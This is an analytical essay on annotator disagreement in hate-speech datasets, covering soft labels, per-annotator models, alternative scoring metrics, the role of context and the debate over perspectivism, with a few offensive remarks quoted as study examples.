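*Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) tested whether soft labels and separate heads help with disputed posts. It used HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowd workers labelled each of 20,148 posts as hateful, offensive or normal. The dataset covers hate speech in general, so many of the posts are explicit.

Annotators disagreed about 48.7 per cent of the training posts and 950 of the roughly 1,900 test posts. On 545 of those 950, at least one annotator chose "normal", so most of the test disagreements were about whether the post was harmful at all. On the other 405 (42.6 per cent), all three annotators chose either "hateful" or "offensive", so they agreed that the post was harmful but not on how harmful it was. Muhumuza and colleagues emphasise the boundary between "hateful" and "offensive", although it accounts for fewer of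 the disagreements.

Annotators disagreed most often on test posts that the majority labelled "offensive" (67.9 per cent), followed by those labelled "hateful" (50.5 per cent) and "normal" (35.5 per cent). This may be partly because "offensive" is the middle category, so annotators who disagree with it can choose either neighbouring label.

The researchers trained three versions of BERT, the 2018 language model. The first used majority labels, the second used soft labels, and the third had a separate head for each of the 106 annotators who had labelled at least 50 training posts. For the third, they averaged the probabilities from all the heads. They scored every version against the majority labels.

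| Result on test posts | Majority labels | Soft labels | Separate heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, agreed posts | 80.1% | 80.2% | 82.6% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts | 57.9% | 57.7% | 54.5% |
| Accuracy, hateful/offensive disputes | 59.5% | 60.5% | 55.3% |
| Accuracy, disputed posts with an "offensive" majority | 45.4% | 46.2% | 24.5% |
| Average confidence when wrong on hateful/offensive disputes | 0.710 | 0.648 | 0.495 |

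All three models did much worse on disputed posts, and soft labels made no significant difference to accuracy on these posts. The model with separate heads widened the gap from 22 to 28 points but was less overconfident when it was wrong. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that training methods can't repair the labels and that the remedy is better annotation design. They recommend a graded scale of harm, annotators from the targeted communities, and human review of posts that are likely to be disputed.

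Scoring models against the majority label may make the alternatives look worse than they are. Suppose a share *p* of all annotators, more than half, would call a post hateful and the rest would call it offensive. Three annotators split two to one for "hateful" with probability 3p²(1 − p), and two to one for "offensive" with probability 3p(1 − p)². The majority label is therefore "hateful" in a fraction *p* of these splits. If *p* is 0.6, a detector that always gives the more popular answer among all annotators will match the majority label on only 60 per cent of these disputed posts. The models' 58 per cent could be close to the best possible score, but three labels per post are too few to estimate *p* well enough to know.

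Unstable majorities are probably only part of the explanation. *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) describes results from ChaosNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. It has 100 labels per example, so its majorities are much more stable. Models were nearly perfect on examples with high agreement but did no better than chance on those with low agreement.

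HateXplain is also a difficult test for separate heads because it has few training labels per modelled annotator, at most about 435 on average, less than a tenth of the number in the Gab Hate Corpus. Averaging the predictions of 106 heads merges the annotators' separate views into a single collective one, as Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge. It also tends to lower confidence on every post. Since the study reports confidence only for errors, it doesn't show whether the model was less confident on difficult posts than on easy ones.

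Other results are more encouraging. Yin, Agarwal and colleagues (2022) report in *AnnoBERT* that representing annotators by their labelling history improved the detection of misogyny on disputed posts. The test set had only 170 disputed posts, and the dataset had only six annotators. However, all the misogynistic posts in the test set were disputed, so keeping only unanimous posts would have removed every misogynistic one. *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration* (2026), a study of images, found that soft labels raised accuracy by 4.0 to 7.1 percentage points on a dataset with many ambiguous items, beyond the gain from correcting the majority label.

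Muhumuza and colleagues have some evidence that HateXplain's annotators weren't just careless. The annotators highlighted the words that justified their labels. For pairs who chose different labels in the hateful/offensive disputes, the overlap (shared words divided by all the words either highlighted) averaged 0.586. For pairs who chose the same label, it averaged 0.568, which is not significantly different. The annotators seem to have noticed the same words and judged them differently. But two people can highlight the same word and understand it differently, especially if it is an allusion. The researchers also can't connect the disagreements to annotators' backgrounds, because they have no demographic information.

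The study doesn't compare annotation designs. Better guidelines can raise agreement, as Röttger and colleagues showed, but the proposed graded scale might not. Xu and Jurgens cite research in which finer scales made ratings more variable. The case for changing the annotation is plausible, but results from three versions of one small model can't establish that better training would fail.

### Scoring without a gold label

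A fairer test of these methods compares predictions with all the labels. Suppose three outsiders and two insiders label four posts. Two detectors estimate the share of annotators who would call each post discriminatory, and each flags a post if its estimate is above 50 per cent.

| Post | Outsiders who say "discriminatory" | Insiders who say "discriminatory" | Observed share | Detector A | Detector B |
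|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| 2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 60% | 100% | 45% |
| 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 40% | 0% | 55% |
| 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 0% | 0% | 10% |

The better detector depends on the score:

| Score | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority | **100%** | 50% |
| Accuracy against individual labels | **80%** | 70% |
| Average gap between predicted and observed share | 20 points | **12.5 points** |
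| Accuracy against outsiders' labels | **100%** | 50% |
| Accuracy against insiders' labels | 50% | **100%** |

Detector A always gives the majority answer. It matches 80 per cent of the individual labels, the highest possible score for a detector that gives one yes-or-no answer per post, because any answer to post 2 or post 3 contradicts at least two people. Detector B estimates the shares more accurately but gives the minority answer on both disputed posts. A platform that wants to find disputed posts for human review might prefer B, while one that automatically removes posts according to majority opinion would prefer A.

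The gap in the third row is half the Manhattan distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between predicted and observed shares across all categories. For ordered scales, researchers can use the Wasserstein distance, which penalises a prediction of 1 more than a prediction of 4 when the label is 5. Cross-entropy is also common, but Xu and Jurgens cite evidence that it can penalise errors unfairly.

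Model rankings also change with the metric on real data. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), a model trained on hard labels had the best F1 score, while models trained on soft labels matched the distribution of annotators' labels much better.

### How much majority scoring overstates performance

A platform must either remove a comment or leave it up, so even a detector that perfectly predicts the distribution of annotators' labels can make decisions that many people reject. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) therefore asked how many annotators would agree with each decision. Their method is now a standard way to argue against scoring only by majority label.

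It first separates stable opinions from slips. Let *f* be the chance that someone gives a label other than their usual one. If they label the same comment twice, their answers will differ with probability

r = 2f(1 − f), so f = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

The researchers applied this to comments that Jigsaw, a Google unit, had collected for toxicity detection. The dataset contains 100,696 repeated labels. For comments that 55 to 60 per cent of annotators called toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1 per cent of the time, which makes *f* about 0.18.

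The next step estimates how many annotators would usually choose "toxic". If *s* is the observed share, the estimate is

s* = (s − f) / (1 − 2f)

The correction raises an observed share of 60 per cent to about 65 per cent, because annotators' slips pull the shares toward an even split. Finally, the method draws many labels from the corrected distribution and checks the detector's decision against each one.

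The researchers applied this to an imaginary detector that always predicts the majority label. It is perfect by ordinary scoring, but when scored against individual opinions it found only 49 per cent of the "toxic" judgements, because the majority had outvoted the people who made the rest. Its ROC AUC, the probability that a detector scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one (with ties counting as half), fell from 1 to 0.73. A real detector's fell from 0.97 to 0.73. An imaginary classifier that always predicts the majority label did much better on two tasks with less room for opinion, with 91 per cent accuracy at recognising objects in images and 99.7 per cent at identifying which sense of a word a sentence used.

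The exact size of the drop is uncertain. When the researchers estimated *f* from patterns across annotators instead of repeated labels, the imaginary detector's ROC AUC was 0.81. The 0.73 figure is also not a strict upper limit, because the imaginary detector gives only yes-or-no answers. A detector that ranked comments by the share of people who object would do better on this measure. The finding that majority scoring hides a great deal of disagreement doesn't depend on these details.

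The correction also removes only inconsistent answers. An annotator who doesn't recognize an allusion will give the same wrong label every time, and the correction will treat that label as a stable opinion.

### The 2025 shared task

The Learning with Disagreements shared task is a competition for systems that predict how people will disagree. In the 2025 round, fifteen teams predicted the distribution of labels, individual annotators' labels, or both (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025, *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*). The four datasets covered irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and whether one sentence follows from another. Unlike the 2023 round, the 2025 round did not include hate speech.

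Irony is the closest of these to implicit discrimination, since readers also have to infer what the writer means. The winning system's average Manhattan distance was 0.422, so its estimate of the share of annotators who saw irony was off by about 21 percentage points. A baseline that gave every post the same distribution was off by about 26. Some of this error is unavoidable, because each post had only about five annotators. If 30 per cent of people would find a post ironic, the share in a random group of five differs from 30 per cent by about 17 points on average.

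Predicting individual annotators' labels was harder. The winning system got 28.9 per cent of the irony labels wrong, compared with 31.6 per cent for always guessing the most common label. No other system did significantly better than always guessing the most common label.

How the systems ranked also depended on which score was used. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, showed a language model examples of each annotator's earlier labels, had it predict that person's label for a new post, and combined the predictions into a soft label. On irony, their system made fewer errors in predicting individual annotators' labels than the competing system twinhter (30.0 against 31.9 per cent), but its soft labels were further from the observed distribution (0.469 against 0.447).

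Examples of an annotator's earlier labels helped the winning system more than demographics did, which had a negligible effect. One team with a smaller model did benefit from knowing annotators' nationality and ethnicity. Leonardelli and colleagues say the best form of evaluation still needs more thought, as the organisers had also said in *SemEval-2023 Task 11* (2023).

Xu and Jurgens find a similar gap in research on fairness, where most evaluations report how accuracy differs between groups but set no threshold for an acceptable difference. They also find that few models account for the labelling task's instructions or layout, even though these can change the labels considerably.

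All the annotators in the shared task's test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition didn't test predictions about new people. A platform would usually need such predictions, because most of its users have never labelled a post for it.

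## What a label can show about prejudice

Even a detector that predicted every annotator's label correctly would only show how people label posts. Its users usually have other questions, such as whether to remove a post or whether its author is a bigot. If most annotators label "we shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" discriminatory, someone could take this as evidence for four different claims: that readers perceive prejudice in the remark, that it breaks a rule, that its author is prejudiced against women, or that it harms women.

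Any of these interpretations of a label can be true without the others. If a woman quotes her manager to complain, and annotators who see only the quotation label it prejudiced, they did perceive prejudice, but the post is no evidence that she is prejudiced. Stronger claims need more evidence. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026), a paper on AI evaluation, treats each such interpretation as a chain of inferences and examines the evidence for each step.

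| Claim | Evidence needed besides the label |
|---|---|
| Readers perceive prejudice in the post | Labels from a large enough sample of a named group of readers |
| The post breaks a rule | The text of the rule, guidance on borderline cases, and any context the rule depends on |
| The author is prejudiced | The author's other posts, conduct and own account |
| The post harms the people it is about | Who read it and how it affected them |

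### Readers, rules, authors and targets

If an annotator sincerely says a text is prejudiced, that is almost all the evidence we need that they perceived prejudice in it. But paid annotators aren't always sincere. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah et al., 2026), a review of 346 papers about annotation, cites research on workers who guess what the client wants because they fear losing their pay. Three or five annotators are also too few to represent readers in general.

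Definitions of hate speech vary so much that anyone who claims a post breaks a rule has to name the rule. A label supports that claim only if the annotators applied the rule as published. The makers of Perspective API publicly defined a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and "likely to make people leave a discussion". But Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the annotation scheme let annotators label a comment toxic if it met only one of the two conditions. A rude joke that was unlikely to make anyone leave could therefore be labelled toxic without meeting the published definition.

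Claims about a post's author are harder to support. The annotators for *Social Bias Frames* guessed whether each author meant to offend. They agreed on this almost as well (alpha 0.46) as on whether the post could offend anyone (0.51), and gave the two labels at nearly the same rate (43 and 45 per cent). Perhaps they mostly inferred intent from offensiveness, but many of the posts came from places where people do write to offend, which could also explain the similar rates.

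When researchers ask writers what they meant or felt, the answers differ from readers' guesses. *Don't Let Me Be Misunderstood* (2020) compared what people said they intended in online comments with what readers perceived. Conversations tended to become slightly less civil after comments whose writers meant to share a fact, but slightly more civil after comments that readers perceived as sharing one. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) found that neither human annotators nor language models could reliably identify the emotions that writers reported about their own texts. Neither study deals with prejudice. Writers have more reason to hide prejudice, so their own accounts would be weaker evidence of it.

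*Annotating for Hate Speech* proposes a rule of thumb for comments that don't recommend any action against a group. The more annotators agree that such a comment is discriminatory, the closer it comes to conscious discrimination. But agreement only shows that readers recognise the stereotype. *Subjective Isms?* (Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat, 2024) discusses the claim that "women need to be protected". A hundred annotators could agree that this treats women as inferior, and the person who wrote it might still have meant it kindly and never thought about what it implies.

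An author's other posts are better evidence of prejudice than extra annotations of the same post. Suppose 20 per cent of a site's users hold a certain prejudice and are three times as likely as other users to make a particular kind of remark. Of the people who make one such remark, 43 per cent hold the prejudice. If each remark is independent evidence, the figure rises to 69 per cent for people who make two and 87 per cent for three. Valette (2024), in *What Does Perspectivism Mean?*, suggests collecting all the tweets of a habitual hater instead of a sample of openly hateful ones, partly because people don't always express hateful views in hateful words. That would help researchers study how prejudiced people write, but someone must first establish that the author is prejudiced.

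Labels show least about harm. *Factoring Hate Speech* (2023), which presents a labelling scheme for posts about Jews, acknowledges that the scheme doesn't record how readers received a message. Perspective's definition of toxicity predicts that toxic comments are likely to make people leave a discussion, but there is evidence against this. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which people spent less time on social media after researchers removed toxic content from their feeds.

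Average use of a platform could rise even if the people demeaned by posts there leave, or stay and feel worse, so a rise in use doesn't show that the posts are harmless. To measure the harm to these people, researchers could hide such posts from a random half of volunteers from the targeted group and compare how the two halves feel and how much they post. Labels from members of the group offer some evidence, but someone paid to rate how harmful a post is may not react to it as they would if they found it under their own photograph.

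### What annotators don't see

Annotators usually see a post without its author, its audience or the conversation around it. *COBRA Frames* (2023), a scheme for describing offensive statements in context, lists the situation and the identities of the speaker and listener as things that affect how people interpret a statement. *Detecting Online Hate Speech Using Context Aware Models* (2017) gives the example of a Fox News reader's comment, "Just remember no trabjo no cervesa" (misspelt Spanish for "no work, no beer"). It appeared under a story about states restoring work requirements for food stamps, where it implies that Latino immigrants abuse food stamps. An annotator who didn't see the headline could read it as a joke about earning a drink.

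Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, measured how much seeing the preceding comment affects the label people give. They had one set of crowd workers label 6,846 Reddit comments with the preceding comment visible, and another set label the same comments without it. One of the labels was "counter-hate", which means that the commenter challenges someone else's hate.

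| Label with the preceding comment | "Hate" without it | "Counter-hate" without it | "Neutral" without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 57.4% | 8.4% | 34.2% |
| Counter-hate | 18.7% | 26.2% | 55.1% |
| Neutral | 9.7% | 8.1% | 82.2% |

In one example, the comment "A brick is more effective" seemed neutral until annotators saw that it answered someone who wanted to hit a woman with a chair. Nearly a fifth of the comments that challenged hate looked like hate when read on their own.

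Judging from the published percentages, about 38 per cent of comments got a different label when annotators could see the preceding comment. The share labelled hate rose only from about 25 to 28 per cent, because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out. A researcher who compared only these totals would have concluded that context hardly mattered.

Some of the changes must be ordinary disagreement, since different people labelled the two versions. Yu and colleagues also searched for conversations containing hate words, where the preceding comment is more likely to matter. *Graphically Speaking* (2025) describes two earlier experiments. In one, context changed 5 per cent of the labels for 250 Wikipedia comments, mostly from non-toxic to toxic. In the other, it reduced the share of tweets labelled abusive from 18 to 10 per cent. A team therefore can't correct for missing context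 by assuming that annotators who see posts without it are always too strict or always too lenient.

### Reliability and validity

Researchers who study intelligence or social class have long had to measure things they can't observe. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, apply their methods to computer systems. They start with a simple model in which each measurement is the true value plus an error. For annotation, it helps to split the error in two:

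*x*<sub>ij</sub> = θ<sub>i</sub> + b<sub>i</sub> + e<sub>ij</sub>

Here *x*<sub>ij</sub> is annotator *j*'s rating of post *i*, θ<sub>i</sub> is the rating the post should get under the chosen definition, b<sub>i</sub> is the error that annotators share on that post, and e<sub>ij</sub> is the individual annotator's own error. Averaging the ratings of *n* independent annotators divides the variance of e<sub>ij</sub> by *n* but leaves b<sub>i</sub> unchanged. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) says that random errors reduce reliability and systematic errors reduce validity. The shared error b<sub>i</sub> is systematic, as when annotators misjudge a post because none of them know what offering a rope means in Iran.

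Jacobs and Wallach consider test-retest reliability the most relevant kind, meaning that repeating a measurement later gives the same result if the thing measured hasn't changed. Perspective failed this test when researchers, described by Hartmann and colleagues, rescored a set of prompts with a later version. About 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 moved the other way. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models. Jacobs and Wallach's account of reliability doesn't include agreement between annotators, which hate speech researchers usually report as their evidence of reliability.

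Validity is a matter of degree, and Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects. The questions below apply these aspects to labels for implicit discrimination.

| Aspect of validity | Question |
|---|---|
| Face | Do the labels look plausible? |
| Content | Do they cover everything in the definition and nothing else? |
| Convergent | Do they match other measures that researchers have already validated? |
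| Discriminant | Do they vary with something irrelevant, such as dialect? |
| Predictive | Do they predict related facts, such as whether members of the targeted group stop posting? |
| Hypothesis | Do they fit what researchers already know about prejudice? |
| Consequential | What happens when people act on them? |

A match with another measure is reassuring only if that measure is sound. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of scores for a defendant's risk of reoffending. Scores based on arrests will match each other, even though they all omit crimes that led to no arrest. Similarly, two datasets that rely on crowd workers from the same country may agree because the workers miss the same references.

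Few teams seem to check whether their measures are valid. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review of AI benchmarks in which more than half either used a contested definition of what they measured or gave no definition, and nearly half offered neither an argument nor evidence for their validity.

Annotators can agree closely and still produce invalid labels. The two annotators of the Fox News comments discussed and practised the task together, then reached a kappa of 0.98 on 648 comments. One of them labelled the other 880 alone, so the kappa covers less than half of the dataset. The high kappa shows that they had learned to apply the same standard. If they had decided during training to count only open insults, kappa could have been just as high, but they would have mislabelled every implied insult. Similarly, the decisions on the Knin cartoon were unanimous, but Meta later reversed them.

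Labels can validly describe how readers are divided even when agreement is low. If half of a country's adults see prejudice in each post in a set, one person's label hardly helps to predict another's, and alpha will be close to zero. But a survey of 1,000 randomly chosen adults would put the share for each post close to 50 per cent, and a second survey would usually come within about four points of the first. The shares are therefore a reliable and valid measure of how adults read the posts, even though the individual labels are unreliable as judgements of those posts.

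### The argument for keeping every reading

*The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) gives the best argument for perspectivism, which is that researchers confuse two meanings of "bias". An annotator whose labels are far from the average is statistically biased but not necessarily prejudiced. If the annotator belongs to the affected community and knows more than the others about a post, the average may be the prejudiced judgement.

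Common quality checks can remove these people. Munir and colleagues argue that relying on kappa and alpha encourages this, because a team can raise them by dropping annotators who disagree. In the Reddit project, for example, Yu and colleagues used a program to estimate each annotator's competence from the labels, discarded the annotator with the lowest score, and repeated this until alpha reached 0.6. They had good reason to worry about careless work on a crowdsourcing site, but the resulting alpha partly reflects their stopping rule.

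Perspectivists don't have to treat every label as a considered opinion. Fleisig and colleagues recommend checks that don't penalise dissent, such as asking people to label the same post twice or including a few posts on which no reasonable person could disagree. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) describes another option, an extra round in which annotators explain their labels so that researchers can separate misreadings from real differences of interpretation.

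For subjects such as toxicity and identity, Munir and colleagues regard the correct label as a distribution of people's lived realities, and they see a single "ground truth" as something that dataset makers manufacture. This view is persuasive as a description of how readers react, but less so when someone has to make a decision. Munir and colleagues themselves had to either include or exclude each paper they considered for their review. They required two of three reviewers to agree in the first round of screening and discussed disputed papers until they reached consensus.

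### One standard, mistakes and prejudiced annotators

Platforms also have to make a single decision, and users can follow a rule only if every reviewer interprets it the same way. Fleisig and colleagues accept that some systems must give one answer for everybody, and cite philosophers who argue that free societies cooperate on fair terms despite lasting disagreement about norms. They argue that majority voting is also a choice of standard, one that gives every annotator equal weight regardless of how much they know or how much the decision affects them. They would rather have teams choose a standard openly. This is a good reply, though it still requires somebody to set the standard.

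Valette objects that perspectivism "mistakes sincerity for truth". An annotator who takes the Iranian tweet for a question about rope has answered honestly and is still wrong. Labels also depend on whether people are tired, hungry or worried, so a dataset that preserves them all describes the annotators instead of the texts. This objection is serious if anyone uses the labels as evidence of what a text means or what its author thinks, but not if the researcher only wants to describe readers. Valette adds that perspectivists have done nothing about the dull, solitary and badly paid work that may cause some of the variation they value.

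Cercas Curry and colleagues object that treating every annotator's view as valid gives equal validity to all positions on racism and sexism, including prejudiced ones. The concern is realistic, since people with more racist beliefs rate anti-Black posts as less racist. They propose asking annotators about offence and hate in separate questions. How offended someone feels is subjective, they argue, but whether a statement contains a sexist stereotype depends on the culture, not on the individual reader.

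This separation would remove some disagreements, because two people can recognise the same stereotype and differ only in how much they mind it. But a test for stereotypes has to exclude people who repeat one to refute it, so annotators would still need context. It is also unclear what to do about prejudices that a culture largely accepts. Cercas Curry and colleagues recognise that such prejudices exist, and call for continuing negotiation with the communities concerned.

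A perspectivist can reply that a team can keep a label without endorsing it. Researchers discovered the link between racist beliefs and lenient ratings only because they had kept the lenient ratings. A team that wants to exclude prejudiced annotators also needs a test for prejudice, and people will dispute that test for the same reasons they dispute the labels. These replies justify storing all the labels, but not giving them equal weight in a moderation decision. Fleisig and colleagues admit that perspectivist researchers rarely say where acceptable disagreement ends.

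### Priority for the targeted group

One way to weight the labels is to give priority to those from the people a post is about. One argument for this comes from Cercas Curry and colleagues, who draw on standpoint theory, a philosophical view about how people's social position affects what they can know. They argue that no guidelines can replace a lifetime of experience, and cite a finding that White annotators were far less competent than Black annotators at identifying anti-Black racism. That finding is true by definition if competence was measured against Black annotators' own labels. Another argument is that if a moderation system makes mistakes about posts on Muslims, Muslims suffer most of the harm, so it seems fair to give their judgement more weight.

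One difficulty is that members of the same group disagree. Black annotators agreed no better than chance on whether to report outsiders' posts containing the n-word. Defenders can answer that priority doesn't require unanimity, since a team could use the distribution of views within the group or follow its majority. Either approach handles the statistical problem, but a majority within a minority can still outvote some of its members, such as gay people in a religious community. A post can also concern two groups whose majorities could differ. For example, a comment about transgender athletes may be about both women and transgender people.

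Somebody also has to decide who speaks for the group. Munir and colleagues recommend that community experts keep a final veto over labels that models produce. This would protect a community from a model that misses its references, but it gives considerable power to a few people, probably chosen by whoever runs the project. Munir and colleagues also favour deliberation among local experts, citing research in which disagreement about hate speech from conflict zones reached 71 per cent. Discussion helps when one person can explain an allusion to the rest, but Valette and the perspectivists both recognise that it can also let dominant members override the others.

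Cercas Curry and colleagues acknowledge that a team probably can't recruit people with the right experience for every post, or even know which experience is relevant. They suggest letting annotators say when they lack it, although people often don't realise they have missed something.

The case for priority is strongest for claims about harm, because members of the group can report their own reactions. For a claim that a post breaks a rule, they can explain references that other reviewers miss, but whether it breaks the rule should depend on the rule. For a claim about what the author thinks, they have no special access to the author's mind. In the study of emotions, human annotators did better when they were demographically similar to the author, and members of a targeted group often aren't similar to the person attacking them.

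### Uses that remain

Labels can still be used to compare how well detectors follow a particular rule. The 36 annotators for *HateDay* (2024), a dataset of tweets, followed extensive guidelines on what counts as hate speech. If one detector matches their labels on hateful tweets much better than another, it probably follows those guidelines better. The comparison is fairer if the annotators saw the context that the rule depends on and an informed reader checked the local references. The result applies only to that rule. Hartmann and colleagues note that when a detector matches labels from the scheme it learned from, the match shows that it follows the scheme, but not that the scheme measures toxicity well.

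Labels can also describe how a specific population reads a set of posts, such as the share of Kenyan women aged 18 to 30 who found them demeaning in 2026. This requires a proper sample of that population and asking its members plainly how they read the posts themselves. The date matters because norms change. Munir and colleagues criticise datasets that treat old labels as permanent facts. Fleisig and colleagues recommend publishing how a team selected its annotators, how many items each one labelled and whose labels it removed, so that others can judge which population the labels represent.

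Disagreement between annotators is useful for choosing which posts to examine more closely. If annotators split over a comment, a reviewer can look up the conversation, ask each annotator what they thought the comment implied, and check any reference that only one of them noticed. The split alone doesn't settle whether the comment is discriminatory.

Using labels to judge people or measure social change is much riskier. Suppose a platform introduces a new rule and the share of posts that annotators label discriminatory falls by half. If the annotators and guidelines stayed the same, the platform can reasonably report that a smaller share of posts appears to break its rule, but not that its users have become less prejudiced. Some users may have left, and others may have switched to allusions that the annotators don't recognise.
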